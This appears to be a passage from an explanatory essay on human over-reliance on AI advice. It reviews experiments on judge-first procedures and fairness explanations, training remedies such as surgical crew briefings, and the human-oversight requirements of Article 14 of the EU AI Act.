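People who see the computer's answer first may never form their own. A judge-first procedure makes them commit to an answer before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this procedure in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They also tested two other ways to interrupt quick acceptance, making people wait for the advice and showing it only on request. Their 199 participants made decisions about nutrition with help from a simulated AI. Taken together, the three designs significantly reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an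 explanation.

People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. In a workplace, staff who dislike a procedure may enter any answer to get past it. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help least.

The West Point cadets also had to judge each aircraft before they saw any advice, and some of them still abandoned correct answers. Judging first is therefore not a complete protection, and the experiment can't show whether it helped, because everyone did it. The procedure also requires time and independent information, which a Patriot operator may not have. And a person who has committed to a wrong answer might defend it against good advice.

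### When explanations don't help

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two earlier experiments in which an AI's explanations did not help people spot its mistakes. In one, by Zhang and colleagues, explanations did not significantly affect trust and could make decisions less accurate. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but did not make them more accurate.

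Daish and colleagues asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to decide whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. Participants made these decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed bias against an ethnic group, in varying order. By design, half of the recommendations were right, judged by whether the person in the record had reoffended.

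Participants agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.305). Agreement alone is not very informative because it includes cases where the AI was right. Because half of the advice was correct, average agreement and accuracy together imply how often people followed correct and incorrect advice.

| | Deciding alone | Advice | Advice and chart |
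|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as right advice | 60% | 68% | 66% |
| Gave the same answer as wrong advice | 40% | 49% | 47% |

The first column shows how often people would have matched the advice without seeing it. Seeing wrong advice raised agreement with it by about nine percentage points, so the chart had only modest over-reliance to remove. If the chart had any effect, it seems to have lowered agreement with right and wrong advice about equally.

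This was a poor test of explanations in general because the chart described the AI's overall bias, using invented figures, and gave no indication of which recommendations were wrong. The chart also lowered participants' average rating of the system's usability from 73 to 65 out of 100. Many participants did not absorb what it showed, since on average they identified the amount of bias correctly only 65% of the time.

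The experiment's title refers to a more encouraging result. The average gap between participants' accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with advice and 11 with the chart. But they made 8, 16 and 32 decisions in those conditions, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Unbiased people who are right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions were not a problem, but chance seems able to explain most of the improvement.

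### Out of the laboratory

None of these trials of remedies for over-trust took place during real work, so they did not measure whether the remedies work there. The Navy's experiments used serving officers, but in simulators. Green wrote that the most promising training would go on to tests at sea. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris, in *Toward Development of a Tactical Decision Making Under Stress Integrated Trainer*, describe growing pressure to train crews aboard ship because budgets and crews are smaller.

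There is better field evidence for teaching people to question each other. In 2010 Neily and colleagues reported on a program for surgical teams at US veterans' hospitals that borrowed from airline crew training. Staff learned to hold briefings before operations and challenge one another when they saw a risk. Annual surgical mortality fell by 18% at 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at 34 that had not yet done so. Neither group of hospitals was a random sample, and surgeons are not supervising a computer. But the training addresses over-trust in a colleague, which was the more obvious problem on the Vincennes.

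### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the article calls "automation bias".

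Warned participants in these experiments still made the errors, which suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Being able to override a system also does little for someone who hasn't noticed that it is wrong. The article allows companies to do more, and they could reasonably start by letting operators practice with failures.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article was to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date, to December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and the courts, so anyone who has to comply will need to see the latest amended text. The Act does not cover purely military systems, and it leaves aircraft mainly to aviation law. The article therefore largely does not apply to the warships and cockpits that gave glass-cockpit syndrome its name.

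When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are important because Skitka's pairs of students, who watched the same aid together, did no better than students working alone.
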